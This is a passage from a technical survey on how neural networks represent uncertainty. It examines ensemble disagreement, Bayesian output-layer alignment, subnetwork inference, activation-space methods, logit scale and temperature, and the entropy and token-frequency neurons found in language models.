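Finding the hidden ensemble members inside a single network would be the most direct evidence. Kirsch took one trained MNIST network, 64 times the base width, and learned ten sets of masks for it without changing its weights. Each set keeps some rows and columns of every weight matrix and drops the others. The search favoured masks that differed from one another and sub-networks that still fit the training data. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width.

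So one wide network does contain varied sub-networks that work, but it is less clear whether they account for the missing disagreement. The search favoured variety, so it may have created some of the disagreement it found. The ten full networks used for comparison had also already lost about three quarters of the base-width disagreement on digits and half of it on clothing. Matching them therefore shows that the sub-networks can recover the disagreement that remains in an ensemble of wide networks, but not that they can recover the disagreement that widening removed.

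For larger image classifiers, Kirsch used a simpler method. These networks compute features for each cell of a grid laid over the image, then average them before choosing a class. Without the averaging step, each cell gives its own prediction, and Kirsch treated the cells as an ensemble. With the finest grid, disagreement among the cells of three ResNet-type models was somewhat better than the original network's entropy at identifying images the model would misclassify, but calibration was worse. Kirsch describes the results as mixed but promising. The disagreement is also hard to interpret, because all the cells share the same weights and differ in which part of the image they mainly reflect. If one cell covers a crow and another covers sky, their disagreement shows that the image is varied and may be unrelated to which other weights would fit the training data.

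### Other explanations and later tests

Ensemble members can also stop disagreeing without any averaging inside the network. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes a problem in which a hidden coin flip sets the probability that a label is 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1, and the result of the flip can't be inferred from the available data. Knowing the result would lower the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. But a network trained on many such problems, each with a new coin flip, does best by always predicting 0.5. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, every member learned to do this, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats late in training. If wider networks get closer to the best prediction in the same number of steps, they would agree more for this reason alone.

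The collapse does not require a large network either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that make predictions about connected items, such as road sensors. Ensembles of standard-sized networks had even lower epistemic uncertainty than earlier work had reported for very large models. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their predictions still agreed when the inputs shifted and errors grew. Something other than width must explain the collapse in these networks, though width may still cause some of the collapse in Kirsch's experiments.

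The broadest test of size so far is in language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models of matching size, and trained 35 sets of their own character-level models. They start from an identity:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{average member's avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{error that remains}}$$

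where $\bar L$ is the average loss of the members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of the ensemble, and $E$ the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Disagreement reveals only the spread. If every member is too small to learn some pattern, they all make the same error and the ensemble shows no sign of it.

The spread fell slowly with model size, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ was between 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. The remaining error fell faster. In one family, trained on web text, ten times as many parameters lowered the spread by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. The spread therefore accounted for a growing share of the remaining error. The decline in the spread doesn't depend on $E$, but the growth rate of that share does, and nobody knows $E$ exactly.

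Some of the collapse in disagreement is legitimate, because larger models make smaller errors and so their predictions differ less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the decline is slow partly because disagreement shrinks more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict. They did not test whether wide networks contain implicit ensembles, so Kirsch's mechanism remains a hypothesis.

In the character-level models, the spread changed little once training had passed 25 bytes of text per parameter, whereas the posterior in Bayesian linear regression with known noise keeps narrowing as examples accumulate. An ensemble's disagreement may therefore be a poor guide to how much text its members were trained on. Model size has a more predictable effect. By the fitted exponents, if two ensembles of language models come from the same family and were trained on the same text, the one whose models have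 a tenth of the parameters should have about 20% to 60% more spread.

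## The spread of the weights and the representation it acts on

In Bayesian linear regression with fixed features and known noise, more data narrows the posterior over the weights, which makes predictions more certain. A neural network learns its features along with its weights, so its predictions can become more certain even if the distribution over its weights does not narrow. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose predictions became more certain with more data while the distribution over their weights grew wider.

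### Wider weights, more certain predictions

Choi and colleagues predicted six properties of molecules, such as boiling point, from datasets of between 2,925 and about two million molecules. They used graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and repeatedly combine each atom's description with those of its neighbours. This produces 64 numbers, the activations $z_1, \dots, z_{64}$, that describe the whole molecule. The layers up to that point have fixed weights, and only the output layer is Bayesian. It multiplies each activation $z_i$ by a weight drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and adds up the products.

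To fit these Gaussians they used variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. The family here treats all the weights as independent. Training minimises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big]}_{\text{error on the data}} + \beta\, \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}$$

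where $q$ is the fitted distribution, $p(w)$ is a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every weight, and $\beta$ sets how much the prior counts. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

They trained 30 networks for each amount of data. When the networks predicted how a compound divides between an oily liquid and water, the average $\sigma_i$ rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training set to 0.11 with 20%, while the prediction error and the standard deviation of the predictions both fell. The other five properties showed the same trends.

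The arithmetic of the output layer allows this. The weights are independent, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, and multiplying a weight by $z_i$ multiplies its variance by $z_i^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] \approx \sum_i z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

(The formula leaves out the layer's bias term, which contributed very little on any dataset.) A weight can be very uncertain without affecting the prediction, provided that its activation is small. Choi and colleagues call the tendency for large activations to fall on weights with small standard deviations latent-posterior alignment. They measure it with a score:

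$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |z_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sum_i |z_i|\;\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Here are three output layers with two weights each:

| Activations | Standard deviations | Average deviation | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.50 |
| (1.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.79 |
| (0.1, 1.4) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.490 | 0.21 |

The layer in the middle row has a wider posterior than the one in the row above but about a quarter of the variance. Swapping its two activations, as in the bottom row, makes the variance 22 times as large without changing the weights.

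A layer with 64 weights scores 0.984 even with no alignment, which leaves little room for improvement. Choi and colleagues therefore report some changes as changes in 1 minus the score. The score rose with the amount of training data for all six properties.

The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the variance but leaves the score unchanged. Within a single network, activation size seems to explain why predictions are more uncertain for some molecules than for others. The 5% of test molecules with the most uncertain predictions had the same pattern of alignment as the rest but larger activations, and they lay near the edges of the region that the data covered.

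### How a posterior can widen as data accumulate

Some alignment follows from the training objective, whatever the network learns. Suppose the labels have Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$, and let $m_i$ be the average of $z_i^2$ over $n$ training examples. For given activations, the objective is lowest when

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = 1 + \frac{n\,m_i}{\beta s^2}$$

Large activations therefore produce small standard deviations. This is the regression rule that an example adds precision only in the direction of its features. Any network with unequal activations will therefore show some alignment, but the increase in alignment with more data still needs an explanation.

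The same expression shows how a weight can become more uncertain during ordinary learning. Let $\beta s^2 = 1$. With 100 examples and an average squared activation of 4, the precision is 401, so $\sigma_i$ is 0.05 and the weight contributes $4/401 = 0.010$ to the average variance. Now suppose there are 2,000 examples and the activation has shrunk to a tenth of its size, making its average square 0.04. The precision is 81, so $\sigma_i$ rises to 0.11, but the contribution falls to $0.04/81 = 0.0005$. With twenty times as much data, the contribution is about twenty times smaller, much as it would be with fixed features. The numbers are hypothetical, but they reproduce the reported averages. In this example, the product $z_i\sigma_i$ narrows even though $\sigma_i$ grows.

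Unused activations could also raise the average. If 60 of the 64 weights kept a standard deviation of 0.05 and the other four returned to the prior's standard deviation of 1 because their activations had dropped to zero, the average would again be 0.11. According to *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), variational training can switch off hidden units because this brings the posterior closer to the prior, rather than because it explains the data better. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that, as a mean-field variational network gets wider, the KL term pulls every output weight towards zero.

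All this assumes that the training loss is the sum of the errors on each example. Choi and colleagues list the loss for their graph network as the mean squared error times 1,000. If the Bayesian version also used a mean, $n$ would drop out of the formula, and more data would not directly narrow the spread of the weights. The fall in uncertainty would then have to come from changes in the representation or in the estimated noise, which would make their account more important.

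### Disrupting and rewarding alignment

To test whether alignment affects uncertainty, Choi and colleagues trained networks with one of three terms added to the loss: an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, an L2 penalty on the length of the activation vector, or an anti-alignment term that rewarded a low alignment score. Each term lowered the score and raised predictive uncertainty on all six datasets. The L1 and anti-alignment terms generally had larger effects than the L2 penalty.

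Prediction error also rose, which makes the result harder to interpret, because a network with a worse representation might well be more uncertain even if alignment played no part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties also changed the size and sparsity of the activations, the capacity of the representation and the course of training. In Hesslow's terms, they removed the supposed cause and several other things with it. They conclude that alignment contributes to uncertainty, but not that it is the only cause.

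They also did the opposite and rewarded a high score during training, tuning the strength of the reward to keep the error about the same. Predictive uncertainty fell substantially, while the average standard deviation of the weights barely changed. This is better evidence than the penalty experiments because accuracy held steady. Still, the score contains the sum of $|z_i|\sigma_i$, which is closely related to the variance, so it is not very surprising that rewarding a high score lowered the variance.

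Calibration, which shows whether the lower uncertainty was justified, stayed about the same on the main dataset and got slightly worse on some of the others. For predicted quantities, ECE compares how often the true value falls inside an interval with how often it should. If the predictions are no more accurate, narrower intervals contain fewer true values, which improves calibration when a network is underconfident and worsens it when the network is overconfident.

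The guided networks did improve on a different measure, showing a stronger association between uncertainty and how rare a molecule's activations were. Maps of the activations also suggested that rarer molecules had more uncertain predictions. This could help a chemist decide which predictions to check with a calculation that takes a lot of computing time. But the measure estimates rarity from the activations, which the reward had rearranged, so it isn't an independent check against the original molecules.

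### What the prior fixes

Alignment also depends on the scale of each activation, which the predictions leave open. Take the layer with activations (1.4, 0.1) and standard deviations (0.1, 0.5). Multiply the second activation by 5, and divide the mean and standard deviation of its weight by 5. The activations are now (1.4, 0.5) and the standard deviations (0.1, 0.1). Every prediction is the same and the variance is still 0.022, but the score has dropped from 0.79 to 0.50 and the average standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1. (Scaling all the activations by the same factor would leave the score alone.)

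One can rescale any output layer of this type so that its standard deviations are all 0.1. The variance is then 0.01 times the squared length of the activation vector. The activations (1, 1) become (2, 2), with a squared length of 8, compared with 2.21 for the better-aligned layer. The difference in alignment now appears as a difference in length, although neither model's predictions have changed. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, describe the general problem that approximate posteriors assign different densities to different parameterizations of the same function.

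The prior is what makes one scale preferable to another, because it has the same width for every weight. For a Gaussian weight and the prior used here, the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big)$$

Leaving the means aside, standard deviations of (0.1, 0.5) add 2.1 nats to the KL penalty, and standard deviations of (0.1, 0.1) add 3.6. If nothing else restricted the activations, training would rescale each activation until $\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 = 1$. A weight whose standard deviation is a tenth of its mean would then have a $\sigma_i$ of about 0.1, and a weight with a mean of zero would have a $\sigma_i$ of 1. On that scale, the data determine a weight with a large $\sigma_i$ poorly relative to its size. So the alignment score can be meaningful, but only because the modeller chose a prior that treats all the weights alike.

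This also affects how to interpret the fall in KL divergence that Choi and colleagues observed with more data. They attribute it mainly to the widening of the weights, because the average of the means stayed near zero. But positive and negative means cancel out, so the average would also be zero if half the means were 1 and half were −1. It therefore can't show whether the means changed in size.

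They varied the influence of the prior in two ways, one of which was lowering $\beta$. This reduced the spread of the weights, especially with plenty of data, but hardly changed the error or the predictive uncertainty. By the variance formula, the activations must have changed to compensate, and a change in their scale would be enough.

Narrowing the prior also reduced the spread of the weights, but predictive uncertainty and error rose, and the score fell. On the main dataset, uncertainty and error rose sharply once the prior's standard deviation was below about 0.01. Choi and colleagues conclude that networks need some freedom in their weights to find a good alignment. Alternatively, training may have failed to scale up the activations enough. Making every activation a hundred times as large would offset a prior a hundred times as narrow, but these networks started from ones already trained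 without the prior, and their activations may not have grown that much.

### Which weights need to be uncertain

Choi and colleagues made only the output layer Bayesian, which leaves out uncertainty about the weights that produce the activations. Earlier work had examined how much is lost under such a restriction. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, started from a trained ResNet-18 with about 11.2 million weights. A Gaussian posterior with the full covariance of these weights would take about 500 terabytes to store. They kept 99.62% of the weights fixed and fitted such a posterior to the remaining 42,438, which took about 7 gigabytes.

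They chose the weights with the largest estimated posterior variance. This rule comes from minimising the distance between the full posterior and the restricted one, under the simplifying assumption that the weights are independent. They made that assumption only to choose the weights, and the final posterior includes the correlations among the chosen ones.

The first way they tried to estimate the variances failed, for a reason that the output-layer formula helps to explain. For a whole network with small, independent uncertainties in its weights, the formula becomes

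$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2$$

In the output layer, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is the activation that the weight multiplies. Daxberger and colleagues found that their initial estimate led them to select weights attached to ReLU units that never activated on the training data. The data had not narrowed the posterior for these weights, so their variance matched the prior's, but the weights had little effect on the network's output. Switching to an estimate that ignores weights with zero training gradients solved the problem.

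With that correction, Daxberger and colleagues tested the small subnetwork on CIFAR-10 photographs altered by 16 types of corruption, such as added noise. At every level of corruption, it gave the true labels a higher likelihood than an ensemble of five networks did. On rotated handwritten digits, it beat all but one of the alternatives. Choosing the same number of weights at random gave substantially worse results, so it mattered which weights were treated as uncertain.

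However, Daxberger and colleagues partly chose the amount of uncertainty. They widened the prior as they reduced the number of uncertain weights, to preserve the size of the predictive variance. With 42,438 of 11.2 million weights uncertain, their rule multiplies the prior variance by 263. They note that performance depends heavily on the width of the prior, which they selected by trying several values.

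Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, go further and dispute that the ideal is to make every weight uncertain. They prove that a sufficiently wide network with $n$ outputs can represent any continuous distribution of outputs for each input using only $n$ random biases, with all the other weights fixed.

The proof treats prediction as a function of the input and some random noise. To predict rainfall, for example, one could draw a number from a bell curve and have the network convert it into an amount of rain, with a different conversion for each weather map. The network must pass both the input and the noise to its later layers, which can then transform the noise into the required distribution. This is impossible if only the output layer is random, because Gaussian weights there always give a Gaussian prediction, whatever the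 activations. Classification does not have this limitation.

The theorem applies to the whole predictive distribution and does not separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the weights. The random biases need not represent a posterior. A network could therefore match the predictions of a fully Bayesian one with all of its randomness in biases that are unrelated to what the data left undetermined.

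In experiments with four methods of approximating the posterior and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues found no systematic benefit from making all the weights uncertain. The results for large image classifiers trained with variational inference are typical. The numbers are the average negative log-likelihood of the true labels, so lower is better, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes:

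| Uncertain weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.214 | 0.944 |
| Input layer | 0.187 | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 0.189 | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.168 | 0.834 |

The best layers to treat as uncertain varied with the approximation method. With SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through in its final stage, the best choice was the input layer and the first block. With a Laplace approximation, making only the input and output layers uncertain did slightly better than making all the weights uncertain. This suggests that the data and architecture alone don't determine where a network's uncertainty belongs.

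A fully Bayesian network might still give the correct answer, if anyone could compute it. Sharma and colleagues examined the most ambitious attempt they knew of, in which other researchers used 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of an image classifier. Three independent runs gave the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for fewer than 60% of images with certain corruptions. Random resamples from a single run agreed on more than 94%, so sampling noise could not explain the differences between runs. Each run had apparently explored only part of the posterior. This leaves no reliable reference for the inputs on which epistemic uncertainty matters most.

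### Fixed weights, uncertain activations

A Bayesian method can treat the outputs of a network's hidden units as uncertain instead of its weights. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) do this for a trained network, keeping every weight fixed. They run the training inputs through the network once and store the values that reach a chosen layer. For a new input, they look up the most similar stored values and compute a variance for each unit with the Gaussian-process formula, in which nearby examples reduce uncertainty.

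With one stored value at distance $d$ and negligible noise, the variance of a unit is

$$c^2\big(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\big)$$

where $c$ sets the maximum standard deviation and $\ell$ is the length-scale. If $c$ is 1, the variance is 0 at the stored value, 0.63 at a distance of one length-scale and 0.98 at two. Later layers carry it forward. A linear layer multiplies each variance by the square of the weight and adds up the results, and a nonlinear function multiplies it by the square of its slope.

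The method doesn't change the network's point predictions. The Gaussian process starts with the unit's original activation function as its mean and then observes values of that same function, so the mean never needs correcting. The method doesn't use the training labels to compute the variance either. Bergna and colleagues set $\ell$ to the median distance between training inputs and $c$ to the spread of each unit's values, without fitting either to the network's errors. Doubling $c$ would quadruple these variances without changing the point predictions.

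For a network trained to classify clothing, this uncertainty was higher for a random handwritten digit than for a random clothing image 99.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for an ensemble. For a network trained on digits, calibration on familiar images worsened, with ECE rising from 0.005 to 0.016.

They also applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, using stored activations from Wikipedia articles. The task was to use the model's epistemic uncertainty to tell other Wikipedia text from general web text. Placing the uncertainty in later layers worked better than placing it in earlier ones, though performance dropped noticeably in the middle of the network. With a late layer and enough stored values, the method beat the best result achievable by uniformly rescaling the logits.

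This shows that layers differ in how well their activations separate the two kinds of text, but not that Llama's training left it less certain about the web text. Bergna and colleagues point out that the model had probably already seen such text, and that the text was unfamiliar only relative to the stored Wikipedia activations. Storing activations from web text instead could reverse the ranking without changing any weights. Two models are therefore comparable under this method only if their stored activations come from the same reference text, or if the reference text is meant to be part of the difference.

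### Dividing the variance among layers

Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, try to measure where uncertainty arises. They study BERT, a transformer that classifies text, and use Monte Carlo dropout to make its predictions vary. Their division rests on the law of total variance. For the activations $h$ at any layer,

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid h)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid h]\big)$$

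The first term is the variation that arises after that layer, and the second is the variation already present in its activations. Applying the formula again at each earlier layer gives every layer a share. Hossain and colleagues report the shares for two questions, one that the accompanying passage answers and one that it doesn't:

| Part of the network | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
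| Embedding | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Layers 1–4, each | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Layers 5–8, each | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Layers 9–11, each | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| Output | 2.1% | 2.3% |

(The word "each" is an inference. The columns add up to about 100% only if the figures apply to single layers.)

The shares grow with depth, but they are nearly identical for the two questions. They therefore don't support Hossain and colleagues' interpretation of the large late share as unresolved ambiguity for the unanswerable question and confident reasoning for the answerable one. The shares also don't measure total variance, so predictions with variances of 0.10 and 0.01 can have the same division among layers. Two examples from a single seed cannot establish a general pattern.

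The shares depend partly on the dropout rates, which Hossain and colleagues set by hand. Feed-forward layers have the highest rate, 0.3, compared with 0.2 in attention layers and only 0.1 in the embedding. Standard dropout at rate $p$ gives a unit with value $h$ a variance of $h^2 p/(1-p)$. This is $0.11h^2$ at a rate of 0.1 and $0.43h^2$ at 0.3, so a feed-forward unit gets almost four times the variance of an embedding unit with the same value. Hossain and colleagues describe the shares as diagnostic and warn against reading them as causes.

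### Moving uncertainty without changing predictions

Predictions alone are not enough to locate a model's uncertainty. For example, a network with one ReLU unit has the output $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$. If $w_1$ is fixed and $w_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.2, the prediction for a positive input is $6x$ with a standard deviation of $2x \times 0.2 = 0.4x$. Fixing $w_2$ and giving $w_1$ a standard deviation of 0.133 produces the same spread, $3x \times 0.133 \approx 0.4x$. So does fixing both weights and adding noise with a standard deviation of $0.133x$ to the ReLU unit's output. For negative inputs, all three versions predict zero with certainty. No test of the predictions could tell the versions apart, so the modeller chooses where to place the uncertainty.

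In all three versions, the trained weights still make the prediction certain for negative inputs and increasingly uncertain for larger positive ones. In bigger networks they also determine which uncertain weights affect a given prediction, which is why Daxberger and colleagues did much better with selected weights than with random ones. An explanation based on parameters can therefore show how a network turns an assumed uncertainty into different variances for different inputs, but not that the uncertainty was in a particular layer to begin with.

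A comparison between models A and B requires that they share the same modelling assumptions, such as which layer is Bayesian and how wide the prior is. Otherwise, their uncertainties may differ even when their trained weights are identical. When the assumptions match, the quantities to compare are the contributions $z_i^2\sigma_i^2$ rather than the standard deviations or the alignment scores, because the contributions stay the same when one rescales an activation and its weight.

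## Neurons and weight norms that set how sharp a prediction is

Even with fixed weights, a network's predictions vary in how spread out they are, and the overall size of the logits strongly affects this. The logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.44 nats. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so two models that differed only in the scale of their logits would be equally accurate.

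### Scale and temperature

The usual way to change the scale on purpose is to divide every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that dividing the logits by a temperature controls entropy without affecting which answer ranks first. A temperature of 0.5 turns logits of (2, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 0). A temperature of 2 turns them into (1, 0.5, 0) and raises the entropy to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers.

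The effect always has the same direction. If $\beta = 1/T$ multiplies the logits, then

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_p[z]$$

where the variance is that of the original logits under the model's own probabilities. It can't be negative, so a larger scale never raises entropy. The size of the effect depends on the input, and it is zero if all the logits are equal.

### Why training enlarges the logits

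Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer $y$. Its derivative with respect to the scale is

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\big(-\log p_y\big) = \mathbb{E}_p[z] - z_y$$

If the correct answer has the highest logit, $z_y$ exceeds the average, so a larger scale lowers the loss. Doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 when the first answer is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 when the second is.

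Suppose a network gives these logits to every example, and the second answer is correct whenever the first is wrong. Doubling the logits then lowers the average loss if the first answer is correct more than 73.5% of the time. If the network gets every training example right, a larger scale always lowers the training loss, so no finite scale minimizes it. On new examples where the first answer is correct only 70% of the time, the same doubling raises the average loss from 0.71 to 0.74. A network that is more accurate on its training data than on new data can therefore become overconfident without any change in its accuracy.

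The same pressure acts on the layers below. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) proves that a small gradient step on a correctly classified example lengthens the hidden vector when an output matrix acts directly on it. This effect shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

Larger weights are an easy way to get larger logits. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, increasing every weight by 10% increases every logit by 33%. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its updates mostly scale up the logits, usually by scaling up the weights. Weight decay opposes this growth. The output layer is a special case. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) argues that as more predictions become correct, the direction that lowers the loss fastest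 in that layer aligns more and more with the existing weights.

Researchers studied this connection between scale and overconfidence earlier in image classification. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo and colleagues reported that the networks of the time were overconfident and that a single temperature, fitted on held-out data, corrected much of the problem. In 2022, Wei and colleagues proposed logit normalization, which divides the logits by their length during training so that a network can't lower its loss just by enlarging them.

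In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), the training objective had a large effect on the scale of the logits but almost none on how well softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions. The experiments used predictive-coding networks, which learn by a procedure different from ordinary backpropagation, and trained them with either cross-entropy or squared error. Over ten seeds, the average length of the logit vector was 11.52 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error. The separation scores were 0.842 and 0.836 respectively, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

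Squared error pushes the output for the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the low scale doesn't mean that the squared-error networks had learned less. With ten classes, a network that matched these targets exactly would give the correct class a softmax probability of only 23%. Two networks can therefore fit the same data equally well but have very different softmax entropies if only one of them was trained to produce logits.

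Logit scale can also explain effects that seem to come from the size of the weights. In grokking, a network's test accuracy jumps long after the network has fitted the training data, and larger weights can lengthen the delay. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) used temperature to change the logit scale independently of the weights, and found that scale accounts for most of this extra delay under cross-entropy loss.

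When modern networks are miscalibrated, they are still usually overconfident, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Language models with only pretraining are a partial exception. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues heuristically that they should be calibrated on questions like their training data if they can predict their own distribution of answers from the question alone. Roughly, if a simple adjustment to the probabilities could lower the cross-entropy, training should already have made it. This fits the arithmetic above. Nobody can predict every next word of a text, so a language model keeps making errors during training, and each confident error pushes the model towards a smaller scale.

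### From the residual stream to the logits

A single temperature applies to every input, but a transformer can also adjust its scale from one token to the next. At each position in the text, it maintains a vector called the residual stream. Each attention layer and each multilayer perceptron (MLP), the other main type of layer, computes something from this vector and adds the result to it.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector $x$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some learned constants, the logits are

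$$z = W_U\,\frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the components of $x$. This operation is LayerNorm. Llama models use a version that doesn't subtract the mean.

Doubling $x$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the logits stay the same. The sharpness of a prediction therefore depends on how much of the length of $x$ lies in directions that affect the logits, not on the total length.

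Suppose $x$ has mean zero and consists of two perpendicular parts, $r$ and $q$, and that $W_U$ maps $q$ to almost nothing. The logits then come from $r$, but the standard deviation depends on both parts. Adding $q$ has the same effect as a temperature of

$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\lVert q \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}}$$

If $q$ is 1.73 times as long as $r$, the temperature is 2, and logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0). If $q$ is only a tenth as long as $r$, the temperature is 1.005. So a component generally needs a large output to change the temperature noticeably this way. But if the stream already contains a large part in the same direction, even a small addition can noticeably lengthen the vector, and one with the opposite sign can shorten it and make the prediction sharper.

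### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in language models work roughly this way. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP, which adds its output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that a few neurons in GPT-2 had large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how they affect the output.

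They searched the last MLP for neurons with a large $\lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$ and a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left[\frac{u_t^\top w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert}\right]$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$. The expression in brackets is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output weights and the token's row. A low variance means that the neuron favours no token much over any other, and softmax cancels any amount added equally to all logits. Weight decay penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons must be useful in some other way.

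To find out how, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the absolute change in loss, which they called the total effect. They then repeated the ablation with the denominator of the final normalization held at its original value, which gave the direct effect. If a neuron acts mainly through the denominator, its direct effect should be much smaller than its total effect.

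The test compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed greatly for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Many analyses treat the denominator as constant, and these would miss most of what entropy neurons contribute.

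The output weights of the six entropy neurons also lie almost entirely in directions that barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed $W_U$ into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the matrix scales a vector in that direction. The values fall sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th direction, so the last dozen or so directions form an effective null space. A random vector would typically have only about an eighth of its length there.

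The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, but its strength varied. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. These percentages compare averages of absolute changes, so they are not exact shares of a total.

Entropy neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, because it makes correct predictions less certain, but it lowers the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's high activation limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

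### Token frequency neurons

Flattening the logits moves a prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens, but a model with no information about the next token would do better to favour common ones. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that move predictions towards or away from the tokens' frequencies in the training data. They used Pythia 410M because its training text was public. The model's higher-entropy predictions tended to be closer to these frequencies.

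They represented the frequencies $f_t$ as a direction in the space of logits:

$$v_t = \log f_t - \mathrm{mean}(\log f)$$

Adding $v$ to equal logits makes the predicted probabilities exactly match the token frequencies in the training data. To find the neurons that act along this direction, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the logits' component along $v$ constant. For some neurons, ablation had much less effect when this component was held constant. They called these token frequency neurons, and also found them in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, for which they estimated the frequencies from similar web text.

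One neuron in Pythia 410M brings predictions closer to the training frequencies by making common tokens less likely, because the model on average gives common tokens too much probability. For example, suppose that three tokens have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Subtracting 0.3 times each token's log frequency from its logit changes the probabilities to about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. These are closer to the frequencies, and the entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.72 nats.

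These neurons link training data to parameters unusually directly, because a statistic of the data defines the direction in which they act. A model trained on text with different frequencies would have a different $v$. This link is to the corpus as a whole, so it doesn't identify which documents made the model uncertain.

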